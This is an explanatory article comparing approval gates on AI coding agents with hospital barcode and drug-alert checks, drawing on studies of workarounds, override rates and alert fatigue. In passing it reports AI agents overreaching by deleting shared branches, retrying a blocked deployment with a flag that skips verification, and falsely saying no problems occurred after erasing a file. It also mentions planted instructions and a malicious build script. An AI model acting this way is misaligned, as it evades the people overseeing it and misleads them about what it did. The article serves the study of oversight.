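# How human workarounds erode approval gates on AI agents

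## Approval gates, overrides and workarounds

An approval gate is a step where an action waits until a person or system allows it. Companies that build AI agents, which can delete files, run programs and send messages on a user's behalf, rely on these gates to keep the user in charge. The most familiar form is the permission prompt, a message where the user can allow or deny one action. Hospitals built comparable steps into their software years earlier, such as a barcode scan before a nurse gives a drug. Researchers have studied what clinicians do with them for about two decades. In both settings, people who meet the same gate many times a day work around it or go through it without checking, so it stops less than its designers expected.

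### How an agent acts, and where a gate can sit

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions through software tools, choosing the steps itself. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a survey of 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents, describes agents as language models joined to ordinary software that calls and runs external tools. This design makes an approval gate possible because the model only produces text, and the software has to act on it. To delete a file, the model writes a tool call, a short structured message that names a tool and what to do with it, and the surrounding program reads the message and deletes the file. The program can also refuse the call or ask a person for approval first. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, states in its documentation that this program, not the model, enforces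 the permission rules. Instructions to the model affect what it tries to do, but not what the program allows.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a code repository. Developers keep some branches on their own machines and share others through a server, where colleagues may depend on them. The agent first listed the branches on the server, a read-only action that a program exempting such actions would run without a prompt. The agent then wrote a pattern to pick out the old branches and issued a command to delete whatever matched.

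If there is a gate, it holds the command and shows it to the user. If the user allows it, the program runs it, the branches disappear from the server, and the output goes back to the model, which picks its next step. If the user denies it, the model gets the refusal instead and has to try something else. To answer well, the user has to work out which branches the command will delete, because it gives a pattern rather than a list. Anthropic thinks this deletion should not run, because the request was vague, nobody could undo the result, and the user may have meant only the local branches. It is a case of overreach, an agent action that goes beyond what the user asked for. Anthropic also lists three other risks, which are honest mistakes about how far an action extends, instructions that an attacker has planted in a file or web page, and a model that pursues a goal of its own. The defence against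 all four is to block the action.

Gates can also be placed at points other than the moment before each action, and Anthropic's user guide *Choose a permission mode* describes several. In plan mode, the agent reads and explores but normally cannot edit the user's code until the user approves a written plan. A plan that included "delete the old branches on the server" would have made the misunderstanding plain before the agent issued the command. When approving the plan, the user also chooses how closely to supervise the work that follows. One option keeps a prompt for each edit, and another passes later decisions to an automated reviewer, a model that decides in the user's place whether an action may run.

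A sandbox, a closed environment that limits what an agent can reach, puts the gate at its boundary, so commands that stay inside run freely and those that reach outside need approval. The branch deletion would need approval because the branches are on a server outside the sandbox. The remaining place for a gate is at the end, when the user reviews the finished changes before accepting them. Claude Code's automated reviewer supports this by blocking the agent, by default, from merging a proposed change that no human has approved. Final review suits edited files because version control keeps the old text, but it doesn't help with the deleted branches, which are already gone from the server by then.

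An approval setting does not always produce an approval gate. In tests in May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner set a permission in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but the chatbot still created an email draft without asking. Manual approval is also becoming less common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that new sessions on its individual and team plans would start with an automated reviewer instead of manual prompts.

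### The hospital counterparts

In a hospital with barcode checks, a nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug's package before giving a drug, and the system compares both with the order. According to *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008), the scan should confirm the right patient, drug, dose, route and time. A drug-interaction alert appears earlier, during ordering, and warns the prescriber that a new drug may interact with one the patient already takes. For high-risk drugs, hospitals often require a second nurse to confirm the drug, dose and patient. Any of these checks can be backed up by a hard stop, a gate that the user cannot pass alone or can pass only through a burdensome extra step, such as telephoning the pharmacy.

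Most of these systems also allow overrides. An override is a recorded decision to proceed despite an alert or a failed check, using a route the system provides. In the barcode systems that Koppel and colleagues studied, a nurse overrides by documenting a dose without a confirming scan, and has to enter a reason. The closest equivalent for an AI agent is when an automated reviewer blocks an action and the user then approves it at the agent's request.

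### What counts as a workaround

Koppel and colleagues define workarounds as staff actions that depart from stated or unstated rules, or from what the system's designers intended. They add that people typically resort to workarounds because the system or the workflow is deficient. Deutsch (2017), in *Workarounds*, an advisory from Pennsylvania's patient safety authority, adds that the person is trying to get care to the patient, or to do so more easily. If we combine these definitions and extend them to agents, a workaround is a way of getting the work done that departs from the procedure a system's designers or managers intended.

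Honest errors, sabotage and authorised overrides are not workarounds. A nurse who scans everything properly and then misreads a syringe has made an error while following the procedure. So has a user who reads a permission prompt, thinks about it, and wrongly allows the deletion. A saboteur wants to cause harm, whereas someone using a workaround wants to finish the job. An authorised override follows a path that the designers built for the purpose, and it leaves a record.

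Overrides and workarounds are harder to tell apart in practice than in theory. Koppel and colleagues report that nurses could use the override function to skip the second nurse's confirmation, although it was not meant for that, and they searched hospitals' override logs for evidence of workarounds. The same ambiguity arises with AI agents. Claude Code has a bypass mode that removes nearly all prompts, and Anthropic's guide recommends it only for isolated containers and virtual machines. A developer who turns it on at a laptop with access to the company's servers is using a vendor-supplied setting to work around the gate. Bypass mode is one kind of standing permission, a setting that lets a class of later actions run without asking.

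### Workarounds that keep the check

Some workarounds help the patient. Deutsch describes three reports in which a barcode would not scan. In one, the nurse called the pharmacy, which told the nurse to type in the patient's name and record number and document the confirmation by hand. In another, the pharmacy found that the drug was not on the hospital's standard list, approved an override, and asked the nurse for a report so that somebody could look into the cause.

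The remaining nurse was already in an isolation room with a high-risk drug when its label failed to scan. The nurse gave the drug, then returned to its storage area and scanned an undamaged package to complete the record. The scan showed that the drug was the wrong medication for that patient.

In *Mindful Workarounds in Bar Code Medication Administration*, a conceptual paper from 2022, Lichtner and Dowding propose a test for whether a workaround defeats the safeguard. They break the barcode procedure into separate verifications. The nurse confirms that the wristband belongs to the patient, for example by asking for a name and date of birth, then scans the wristband to open the right record, then scans the drug against that record. The nurse does all this for one patient at a time, before giving any drug, and pays attention to any alert. A workaround "nullifies" the safeguard if it leaves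 out any of this, but not if it completes every verification in a different way. For example, the safeguard survives if the wristband has come off the patient's arm but the nurse still checks with the patient that its barcode is correct.

The isolation-room case fails this test on timing alone, so it would have failed even if the drug had been right. The two pharmacy cases pass only if the pharmacy's confirmation can replace the scan. Lichtner and Dowding do not address whether it can, but it seems sensible to assume so, since the scan is meant to verify the drug before the patient gets it.

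Conversely, Lichtner and Dowding point out that a nurse can comply perfectly and still give the wrong drug. If a doctor enters an order in the wrong patient's record, the wristband matches the record, the package matches the order, and every scan succeeds. The main barrier left is a nurse who knows the patient and questions the order, which is what they mean by "mindful" use. They offer no data on how often nurses do this, and they accept that a thoughtful nurse can still choose a workaround that nullifies the check. Deutsch's cases come from an incident-reporting system, so they can't show how often nurses do this either. The two papers do establish that a count of workarounds is a poor measure of danger.

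The test applies to agents with little adjustment. A user who denies the branch deletion, goes through the list, asks the colleagues concerned, and deletes three branches by hand has abandoned the agent's procedure but verified everything that mattered. If the user instead allows the command and then reads the list of deleted branches, the check comes after the action, as it did in the isolation room.

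### Accounting for what a gate stops

A dangerous action can get past a gate for quite different reasons, and a bare approval rate (the share of requests that reviewers approve, safe or not) gives no clue which one applied. It helps to split the outcome into four factors:

share stopped = reach × examination × recognition × refusal

Reach is the share of dangerous actions that arrive at the gate, rather than running under a standing permission or by some other path. Examination is the share of those arrivals that the reviewer actually looks at. Recognition is the share of examined actions that the reviewer sees are dangerous, and refusal is the share of recognised ones that the reviewer turns down. Each factor counts only the actions left from the previous step, so the formula holds by arithmetic and does not assume that the steps are independent. It leaves out dangerous requests that someone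 denies without reading, and it weights all dangerous actions equally, whether they lose a branch or a database.

The numbers below are invented. Each row starts from 1,000 dangerous actions.

| Invented case | Reach | Examination | Recognition | Refusal | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 50% | 60% | 90% | 216 |
| Prompts that explain the command better | 80% | 50% | 90% | 90% | 324 |
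| Prompts for every action, and tired users | 100% | 35% | 60% | 90% | 189 |

At the starting point, 200 of the 1,000 dangerous actions run under standing permissions, without review. The user approves 400 of the other 800 unread, sees the danger in 240 of the 400 examined, and refuses 216. The gate therefore stops 21.6% of the dangerous actions. The catch rate, the share of dangerous requests that a reviewer refuses, is higher, at 27% (216 of 800). A researcher who watched only the prompts would report that figure and miss the 200 actions that ran without one. In the bottom row, the company abolishes standing permissions, which raises reach to 100%. But users now see many more prompts and read fewer of them, and the gate stops fewer dangerous actions than before. Whether real users behave this way is an empirical question. The arithmetic shows only that they could, and that adding gates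 does not necessarily improve safety.

Research on human oversight supports part of this breakdown. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks. It says that catching errors depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. Those conditions correspond fairly closely to recognition and refusal. The hospital studies are more useful for reach and examination. Koppel and colleagues describe second nurses who confirm a high-risk drug without reviewing it, so no examination takes place even though the record shows a completed double check.

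An automated reviewer can recognize that an action is dangerous and still approve it. When Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its automated reviewer had let pass, it found that the reviewer had correctly identified the danger in most of them. The reviewer had then treated something the user said earlier, such as "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), as consent to an action the words did not cover.

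Article 14 of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while these are in use. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the article applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products of Annex I. It mentions people's tendency to over-rely on a system's output but sets no minimum catch rate.

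### How far the hospital comparison goes

Hospitals are worth looking at because the evidence from them is good. Koppel and colleagues studied five hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They made 62 structured observations of nurses at work, shadowed others, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings, and analysed override logs covering more than 300,000 drug administrations. They report that any one of these methods alone would have found only some of the workarounds. Other researchers have run randomised trials of alerts and hard stops. The evidence on agents is much newer, and much of it comes from the companies that sell them. Michael and Roesner tested five commercial products but could not inspect the internal rules of any of them.

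The comparison is weakest on whom the gate checks. A barcode scan checks the nurse who holds the scanner. That nurse prepared the drug and often knows the patient, so skipping the scan still leaves a trained person's judgement in place. The user at a permission prompt is checking a command that the agent wrote, and may not have followed the steps that led to it. If the user clicks without reading, no person has considered the action at all, so the same lapse can do more harm with an agent. The second nurse's check is closest to the agent case, because that nurse also judges what somebody else is about to do.

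The causes of workarounds also differ. Many of those that Koppel and colleagues recorded began with a torn label, a soaked wristband or a failing battery, which a developer at a terminal doesn't have to deal with. Findings about frequent interruptions probably transfer better than findings about broken equipment. Finally, an agent can look for another route when a check fails, unlike a drug that fails a scan. In one case from Anthropic's log, a deployment command failed a preliminary check, and the agent tried again with a flag that skipped the verification.

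## Passing a check without doing what it checks

A barcode system compares scanned codes, so it cannot detect whether the right patient swallows the right tablet. The hospital relies on the nurse's routine to ensure that the codes belong to the patient being treated and the drug being given. In many of the workarounds that researchers have recorded, the codes still match, but the routine no longer ensures this.

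### What each scan should establish

In the routine that Koppel and colleagues describe, the nurse scans an ID badge to log in, takes the drug from a supply area, and compares its label by eye, without a scanner, with the electronic record of what the patient should receive. The nurse then scans the drug's package and the patient's wristband. A match between the package and the order should confirm the drug, dose, route and time, and the wristband scan should confirm that the order is for the person in the bed. The nurse then gives the drug and documents it. Lichtner and Dowding allow the two scans in either order.

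The drug scan shows only that a scanner read the code on a package, which is no evidence about the tablet if someone has already taken it out. The wristband scan shows only that the scanner read some patient's code. Any further conclusion depends on the wristband being on the patient's arm, so that a nurse has to be at the bedside to scan it, and on a sealed package containing the drug named on its label. Both assumptions hold on an ordinary round, which is why the system works.

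### Fifteen workarounds at five hospitals

Besides the observations, interviews, meetings and override logs, Koppel and colleagues used failure modes and effects analysis, in which a team maps a process and lists every way each step could go wrong. At one of the five hospitals, pharmacists, nurses, engineers and physicians listed 202 possible failures, 92 of them involving the barcode system. The researchers kept a workaround on their final list only if somebody had observed, reported or documented it, and they checked hospital policy to confirm that it departed from the rules. They ended up with 15 types of workaround in three groups.

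Seven of the 15 workarounds omit a step. In six of them, nurses do the omitting. They give a drug without scanning the patient, or without scanning the drug. They scan the drug but don't visually check its label, relying on the alarm to catch any mistake. They miss extra instructions behind an on-screen icon, fail to verify a new order before giving the next dose, or bypass the second nurse's confirmation. In the seventh, physicians fail to review the electronic record of current drugs, which some of them had no login for.

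In one workaround, the nurse documents a dose before the patient has taken it, often because the system prompts for the entry right after the scan, when the nurse still has tablets to crush or an infusion to assemble.

The other seven add or change a step without authorisation:

- scanning a copy of the patient's barcode instead of the wristband
- preparing and carrying several patients' drugs at once
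- scanning a label that is no longer attached to the drug
- scanning one package several times when the dose needs several packages
- taking the scanner into the room and leaving the cart, with its visible alarm, in the corridor
- giving part of a dose and documenting all of it
- switching off the audible alarm

Koppel and colleagues traced these workarounds to 31 probable causes: 11 in the technology, 12 in the organisation, three in the task, two to do with the patient and three in the surroundings. Few causes correspond to a single workaround. Giving a drug without scanning it was linked to 19 of the 31, and slow or difficult scanning procedures contributed to 14 of the 15 workarounds. Some hospitals had made things worse while trying to help. Staff found barcodes hidden under a sticker reminding them to scan. After a few batteries failed, staff kept the rest charging continually, which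 made those fail sooner. The researchers found no malice behind any of the 15 workarounds and doubted that more rules would reduce them.

In one month of logs from four of the hospitals, nurses overrode the barcode system on 31,772 of 307,698 drug administrations (10.3%). For 24,620 of those overrides, the only logged reason was that the barcode would not scan, with no indication of whether the label or the scanner was at fault.

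Koppel and colleagues warn against reading 10.3% as the rate of workarounds. A nurse who scans a copied wristband gets a match and has nothing to override, so that dose is among the roughly 90% that look normal in the log. Over a later year, the same four hospitals also logged 23,828 mismatch alerts after which the nurse apparently changed the drug or the patient instead of overriding. That is nearly four for every 1,000 scans, so the check was catching real mistakes even while people were working around it.

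### The copied wristband

Koppel and colleagues found copies of patients' barcodes on doorjambs, carts, clipboards, supply closets and the scanners themselves. Some nurses carried copies on belt rings, and others wore several on a sleeve. Scanning a copy lets a nurse avoid waking a sleeping patient or walking to the bedside with a cart that may not fit through the door. It also passes the computer's check, which requires a patient scan before the nurse can enter documentation in the normal way.

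Suppose a nurse keeps copies of two patients' wristband codes on a cart in the corridor. The nurse scans the copy for the patient in room 1, then that patient's blood thinner. The system finds a matching order that is due and raises no alert. The nurse then walks into room 2 by mistake and gives the drug to the patient there. The system matched the drug to the room 1 patient's order correctly, but nobody scanned the wristband of the patient in room 2. That scan would have opened a record with no order for a blood thinner, and the system would have raised an alert before the nurse gave the drug.

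The record now shows a verified dose for the patient in room 1, who received nothing. The next nurse has no reason to make up the missed dose or to watch the patient in room 2 for bleeding. If the first nurse had skipped the scan and overridden the system, the mistake would have been the same, but the record would show that nobody had confirmed the patient's identity.

The drug scan still works with a copied code, so a tablet of the wrong strength for the patient in room 1 would still trigger an alert. A careful nurse can also check the copied code's details with the patient, which would satisfy Lichtner and Dowding's test, but then scanning the copy does nothing to confirm who is in the bed.

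### How often it happens, and what goes wrong

Koppel and colleagues measured neither the frequency of each workaround nor any harm to patients. A decade later, *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2018) measured how often workarounds occurred in four Dutch hospitals and whether they were associated with medication errors. Observers accompanied nurses on their rounds and recorded 5,793 drug administrations to 1,230 patients. A follow-up on the same data, *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues, 2020), explains that the observation was "disguised", meaning that the nurses knew they were being watched but not exactly what the observer was writing down. This made it harder for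 them to change the specific behaviour under study, although they may still have taken more care in general.

The 2018 abstract reports workarounds in 66% of drug administrations, and the follow-up reports them in 3,633 of 5,793 (62.7%). In 36% of the administrations with a workaround, the nurse broke the procedure outright, typically by not scanning at all. Another 28% involved problems with scanning the patient, mostly because the patient had no wristband on. Problems with scanning the drug, including ignored alerts and scanning for several patients together, made up 11%.

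Errors were more common where there was a workaround, with an odds ratio of 3.06 after adjustment for other factors (95% confidence interval 2.49 to 3.78). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this ratio does not mean that errors were three times as common. If, hypothetically, errors affected 20% of doses without a workaround, the odds would be 0.25. Multiplying by 3.06 gives odds of 0.765, which corresponds to errors in 43% of doses with a workaround, a little over twice as many.

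The study doesn't establish that the workarounds caused the extra errors, because nobody assigned nurses at random to scan or not to scan. An understaffed evening could lead to both a skipped scan and a wrong dose, and so could a confused patient who has pulled off the wristband. Of the errors, 78% were omissions, meaning doses that the patient should have had and didn't. A nurse who forgets a dose won't scan it either, so the error may sometimes have caused the missing scan, depending on how the observers classified forgotten doses. Only 8% of the errors involved drugs that nobody had ordered, which a scan is well suited to stop. I expect skipped scans to cause some errors, since Koppel and colleagues' logs show scans preventing them, but the figure of 3.06 doesn't measure how many.

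Two observers found similar habits when they accompanied 44 nurses on two wards of a Norwegian hospital in late 2019 and early 2020, while the nurses gave 884 medications to 213 patients. The nurses departed from the scanning procedure when giving drugs to 71% of the patients. They left 29% of the medications and 20% of the wristbands unscanned. Much of this was beyond the nurses' control. They scanned 91% of the doses that had a usable barcode, which implies that about three-quarters of the unscanned doses had none. For 11 patients, a scan stopped the nurse from giving a drug that a colleague had dispensed wrongly.

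Scanning does not seem to become more consistent once staff get used to the equipment. *Barcode medication administration system use and safety implications* (2025) reports that scanning rates on five hospital wards fell over the first 16 months after the system arrived. Staff changed what they were doing after 37% of the alerts. The patient safety organisation ECRI put barcode workarounds among its top ten concerns for 2024, according to Outpatient Surgery's *Ideas That Work* (2024).

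### Tokens and facts

A machine cannot easily detect the facts a hospital cares about, such as whether this is the right patient. Designers therefore have it check for something it can detect that normally accompanies the fact, such as a code on a wristband. The code is a token that stands for the patient's identity, and the gate opens when it receives the token. As long as establishing the fact is the easiest way to get the token, people who present the token have usually established the fact. Once somebody finds an easier way, a person in a hurry has a reason to use it, and the gate still opens.

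| Check | Token | Fact it stands for | How someone supplies the token alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient scan | A code belonging to the patient | The person in the bed is that patient | Scans a copy on the cart |
| Drug scan | A code from a package | The patient is about to get what the label describes | Scans one package several times, or an empty one |
| Second nurse's check | A confirmation in the record | Another nurse examined the drug and dose | Confirms without looking |
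| Documentation | An entry for a completed dose | The patient took the drug | Makes the entry beforehand |
| Permission prompt | A click on "allow" | The user knows what the action will do and wants it | Clicks without reading, or with no means of knowing |
| Code review | An approval | Somebody examined the change | Approves without studying it |

A copied barcode can be scanned when the patient isn't there. A second nurse has to be present to sign, but can sign without checking anything. Clicks and approvals are like the signature in that they show a person was present and pressed something, but not that the person checked what they were approving.

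This account doesn't cover the largest group of workarounds in the Dutch hospitals, in which the nurse didn't scan and so produced no token. Dead batteries and missing wristbands explain many of these cases better than nurses' shortcuts do. The difference matters mainly to a manager reading the records, who can see that a scan is missing but will see a scan made without the check as compliance.

### Commands that hide their effects

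With AI agents, the token can be empty even when the user is paying attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub, a site where developers share code and report faults. Of the 290 reports, 158 involved confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a flaw with no demonstrated effect. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its output.

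They list the user's review as a contributing cause in 105 reports. In 80 of these, actions ran under automatic approval, so the user saw no prompt. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files, which they call "uninformative approval". A few reports fall into both groups.

For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks like routine installation, but the command runs whatever code is in `setup.py`, and the prompt shows none of it. In another case, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in a file. The agent asked permission to run a dense line of shell code that checked whether the file existed, printed an error if it didn't, replaced the word and searched the result. The only sign that the file was outside the project folder was two dots before its name.

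Zhong and colleagues also describe a hypothetical case in which an agent asks to run `cargo build`, the usual command for compiling a Rust program, on a project that relies on a malicious package. The user sees a request to build the program and approves it. The package's build script then reads the user's private login key and changes the command-line settings.

The nurse with the copied wristband could have walked to the bed and scanned the real one, but a user who reads every character of `python3 setup.py` still has to open the file to learn what it will do. In terms of the earlier formula, examination can be complete while recognition fails. Reading prompts more carefully would help with the Codex command but not with the other two. The closest hospital case is the doctor's order in the wrong patient's record, which passes every scan.

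Thirty-one out of 290 is about 11%, but that figure doesn't measure how often uninformative prompts cause damage, because people write public reports when something has gone wrong or when they have found a flaw. Nobody knows how many opaque commands users approved in the same two years without trouble, or how many of the users in these reports would have refused if they had understood the command. The reports do establish that a real user's click to approve an action can carry no information about whether the action is safe.

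A user who checks afterwards can run into the same problem if they rely on the agent's closing summary instead of looking at the files. In one report, an agent stated that no problems had occurred just after it had erased a file. In 68% of the cases where the reports showed how the agent reacted to the damage, it carried on as if nothing were wrong.

### Code changes that nobody comments on

A colleague usually reviews a pull request before anyone merges it into the shared code, and their approval is meant to show that they examined the change. But approval without a comment can follow an hour of careful reading or no reading at all, so researchers have to infer how careful the review was from evidence such as comments and delays.

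*On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) compared changes from the same open-source projects over the same period. Of the merged changes that people made with an AI agent, 79% had drawn no comment or review from anyone except the author and automated tools, compared with 20% for people working alone. The gap was widest for contributors with no earlier code in the project, who normally get the most feedback but here got the least. Their AI-assisted changes took an average of 0.18 days to merge, a little over four hours, compared with 3.68 days for their unassisted counterparts.

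This looks like rubber-stamping, but another possible explanation is that people use agents for easier jobs, which Gao and colleagues suspect but did not test. Their results also count against the idea that reviewers relax whenever AI has written the code. Of the changes that agents submitted under their own accounts, only 1.3% closed without human comment or review, and projects rejected nearly half. Perhaps a human name on a change reassures reviewers that somebody has already looked at it. The name would then be a token too, though the study can't confirm this.

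Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that 61% of 33,596 agent-written changes in popular projects had no recorded review. But when they compared changes within the same projects, people had visibly taken part in 30.1% of the agent-written changes and 30.8% of the human-written ones, so most of the apparent neglect reflects which projects use agents. However, about 26% of human comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix something, compared with 1.6% on human-written changes.

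Duma and colleagues also tried to separate real evaluation from remarks such as "lgtm" (looks good to me), but gave up because their annotators disagreed too often. So even with the full text of a review, researchers could not reliably tell whether the reviewer had examined anything.

Evidence from one company suggests that the volume of changes affects review more than AI authorship does. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 196,212 changes by 802 developers at a software firm whose technology chief had told staff to double their output with AI. Between early 2024 and April 2026, the share of changes that received a human review with a written comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved silently, without a comment, stayed near 50%. Because the number of changes had roughly tripled, the typical reviewer gave about twice as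 many silent approvals a month as before, but still wrote comments on only about three reviews.

A study by He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Changes that the firm had labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments than the others and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. This offers some reassurance about quality, although the researchers point out that the measure misses many defects.

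Other studies are similarly divided. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' changes merged faster than human ones, yet changes from four of the five agents it covered received more comments on average. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. By contrast, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that researchers who studied agents' changes merged without comment could not attribute the lack of comments to code quality. Together, the studies give good evidence that silent approvals accumulate when reviewers face more changes than they can read, but much weaker evidence that reviewers take less care over a change because AI wrote it.

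### Barcode workarounds with no agent counterpart

A nurse holding a pill can give it whatever the scanner shows, but a permission prompt that works as designed holds the action until the user answers. So the most common Dutch workaround, not scanning at all, has no counterpart at a prompt. A user can get the same result only by granting a standing permission beforehand, which removes the prompt. The muted alarm and the cart in the corridor don't carry over either. A nurse who misses an alarm may still give the drug, but an agent waits if its user misses a prompt.

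Several other barcode workarounds depend on physical objects. A nurse can scan one package and give a tablet from another, or record giving a full syringe and inject less than half of it. At an approval prompt, by contrast, the program runs the command it displayed, so an approval can't apply to a different command. The user may still misjudge what the command will do.

The copied wristband has no close equivalent in agent approvals, because a click leaves nothing to copy and reuse. A developer who is tired of clicking also has little reason to fake an approval when the product has a setting that turns off the approval prompts. Carrying several patients' drugs at once might be similar to running several agents and approving a command in the wrong window, but that is a guess.

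The workarounds that transfer best to approval gates on AI agents need no equipment. In one, a nurse scans without reading the label, trusting the alarm to catch any mistake. In another, a second nurse confirms a dose without looking at it.

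## Approving without reading

In about 2003, physicians at the Erasmus University Medical Center in Rotterdam complained that their new prescribing system showed them too many useless alerts. They also admitted that they often confirmed orders without reading the alerts, as van der Sijs recalls in *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2009). Neither an override log nor a click on "allow" shows whether anyone read the message, so researchers have had to look for indirect ways to tell a considered approval from an automatic one.

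### How often prescribers override drug alerts

Prescribing systems warn clinicians about excessive doses, allergies and drug interactions. *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 papers and reported that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts. The main exception was alerts about serious overdoses, where they overrode only about a quarter.

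The figures have hardly changed since. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2% across 23 studies. The newest review, *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), covers 44 studies of interaction alerts and puts the combined override rate at 79.8%, with single studies between 55.4% and 95.7%. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) gives a combined rate of 90% from 16 studies. The combined rates differ by ten points because hospitals vary so much, but at either rate prescribers override most of the alerts they see.

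### Why an override can be correct

The software checks drug names against a list of known interactions, but the prescriber usually knows much more about the patient. If a patient has taken two interacting drugs together for years, with regular blood tests, the same alert can appear each time the doctor renews the prescription. According to Poly and colleagues, the reasons prescribers most often enter for overriding an alert are that they will monitor the patient and that the patient has tolerated the drug before.

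Two of the older studies that van der Sijs describes classed 36.5% and 39% of alerts as false alarms. Even a valid alert may not call for a different prescription. In one of the two studies, reviewers agreed with 95.6% of physicians' overrides of valid alerts.

The override rate is therefore a poor guide to how many mistakes prescribers make. In one outpatient study that Poly and colleagues include, prescribers overrode 77.4% of allergy alerts and 60.2% of interaction alerts, but reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the interaction overrides. For every 100 alerts of each kind, prescribers wrongly overrode about six allergy alerts and 53 interaction alerts.

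Reviewers' standards also differ. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers the same three years, 2009 to 2011, at primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, where prescribers also overrode 60% of interaction alerts. The researchers picked the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, sampled eight overrides from each, and judged 68.2% of the 496 appropriate. The two teams probably used different standards, since it's hard to believe that the heaviest overriders at one set of practices were more than five times as likely to be right as the average prescriber at another. O'Sullivan and colleagues found studies that classed 3.2% of overrides as inappropriate and others that classed over 90% as inappropriate. Only five of their 44 studies looked at what happened to patients.

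An override can be appropriate even if nobody read the alert. If nine alerts in ten are irrelevant, a doctor who dismisses them all unread will be right nine times out of ten. In a survey of British general practitioners in van der Sijs's thesis, 22% admitted overriding drug interaction alerts without checking them.

Researchers usually call this "alert fatigue", often without saying how they would recognise it. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found a working definition in just one, which used the number of alerts as a proxy. They expect prescribers with alert fatigue to override every type of alert at a similar rate. If prescribers wrongly dismiss one type much more often than the others, they may have misjudged how serious it is, and a clearer warning might help more than fewer warnings. Ray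 and colleagues suggest measuring fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline. They haven't yet tested this measure, but it distinguishes a prescriber who has stopped paying attention from one who has good reasons to disagree.

### Overload and desensitisation

A stream of alerts could weaken a clinician's response in at least two ways. Under overload, the clinician receives more messages than there is time to sort and misses useful ones among the rest. Under desensitisation, a message loses its effect as the clinician gets used to it. Hospitals should remove useless alerts if the problem is overload, but retire old alerts or change how they look if it is desensitisation. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested both explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using three and a half years of records from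 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York.

These clinicians received both drug alerts and clinical reminders. The reminders usually appeared when a clinician opened a patient's record, and they recommended care such as a vaccine or a cancer screening. The typical clinician received 4,227 reminders and 966 drug alerts a year, and accepted 19.4% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts. The reminders are more informative because acceptance of drug alerts could hardly fall any further.

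For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. This effect compounds, so if clinicians who saw three reminders per visit accepted 20% of them, the model would predict 14% for those who saw four and about 10% for those who saw five. About a quarter of a typical clinician's reminders had already appeared for the same patient in the same year, and each increase of five percentage points in that share went with a 10% lower chance of acceptance. The number of patients or visits a clinician handled made no detectable difference.

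Ancker and colleagues read this as support for the idea that complex work and uninformative messages overload clinicians. That seems reasonable, but the study compares clinicians who differed in other ways, and it didn't vary the number of reminders experimentally. Clinicians who see many reminders tend to have sicker patients, and a single visit has room for only so many vaccines and tests, so a doctor could read five reminders carefully and act on one. Low acceptance may also partly cause repetition, because a dismissed reminder is likely to come back. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit also accepted more reminders, which doesn't fit a simple overload explanation. The researchers hadn't expected this and suspect that it reflects patients who take many drugs.

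Badly timed alerts could produce the same numbers. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, quotes a clinician who opened a patient's chart for a specific purpose and got an alert about the patient's resuscitation status. The clinician understood the alert but dismissed it because updating the status "right then is not a priority".

### Habituation

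Desensitisation is close to what psychologists call habituation, the decline in attention to a message that a person has seen many times. To look for it, Ancker and colleagues tracked each month how often 46 clinicians accepted six reminders that the clinics had introduced during the study. With habituation, acceptance should have peaked early and then dropped. Only one reminder, for flu vaccination in patients over 65, showed that pattern, probably because patients who came in late in the season had already had the vaccine elsewhere.

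A randomised trial by Embi and Leonard, which Ancker and colleagues cite, suggests the opposite. Its alerts asked doctors to consider patients for a clinical trial, and the doctors' response rate fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

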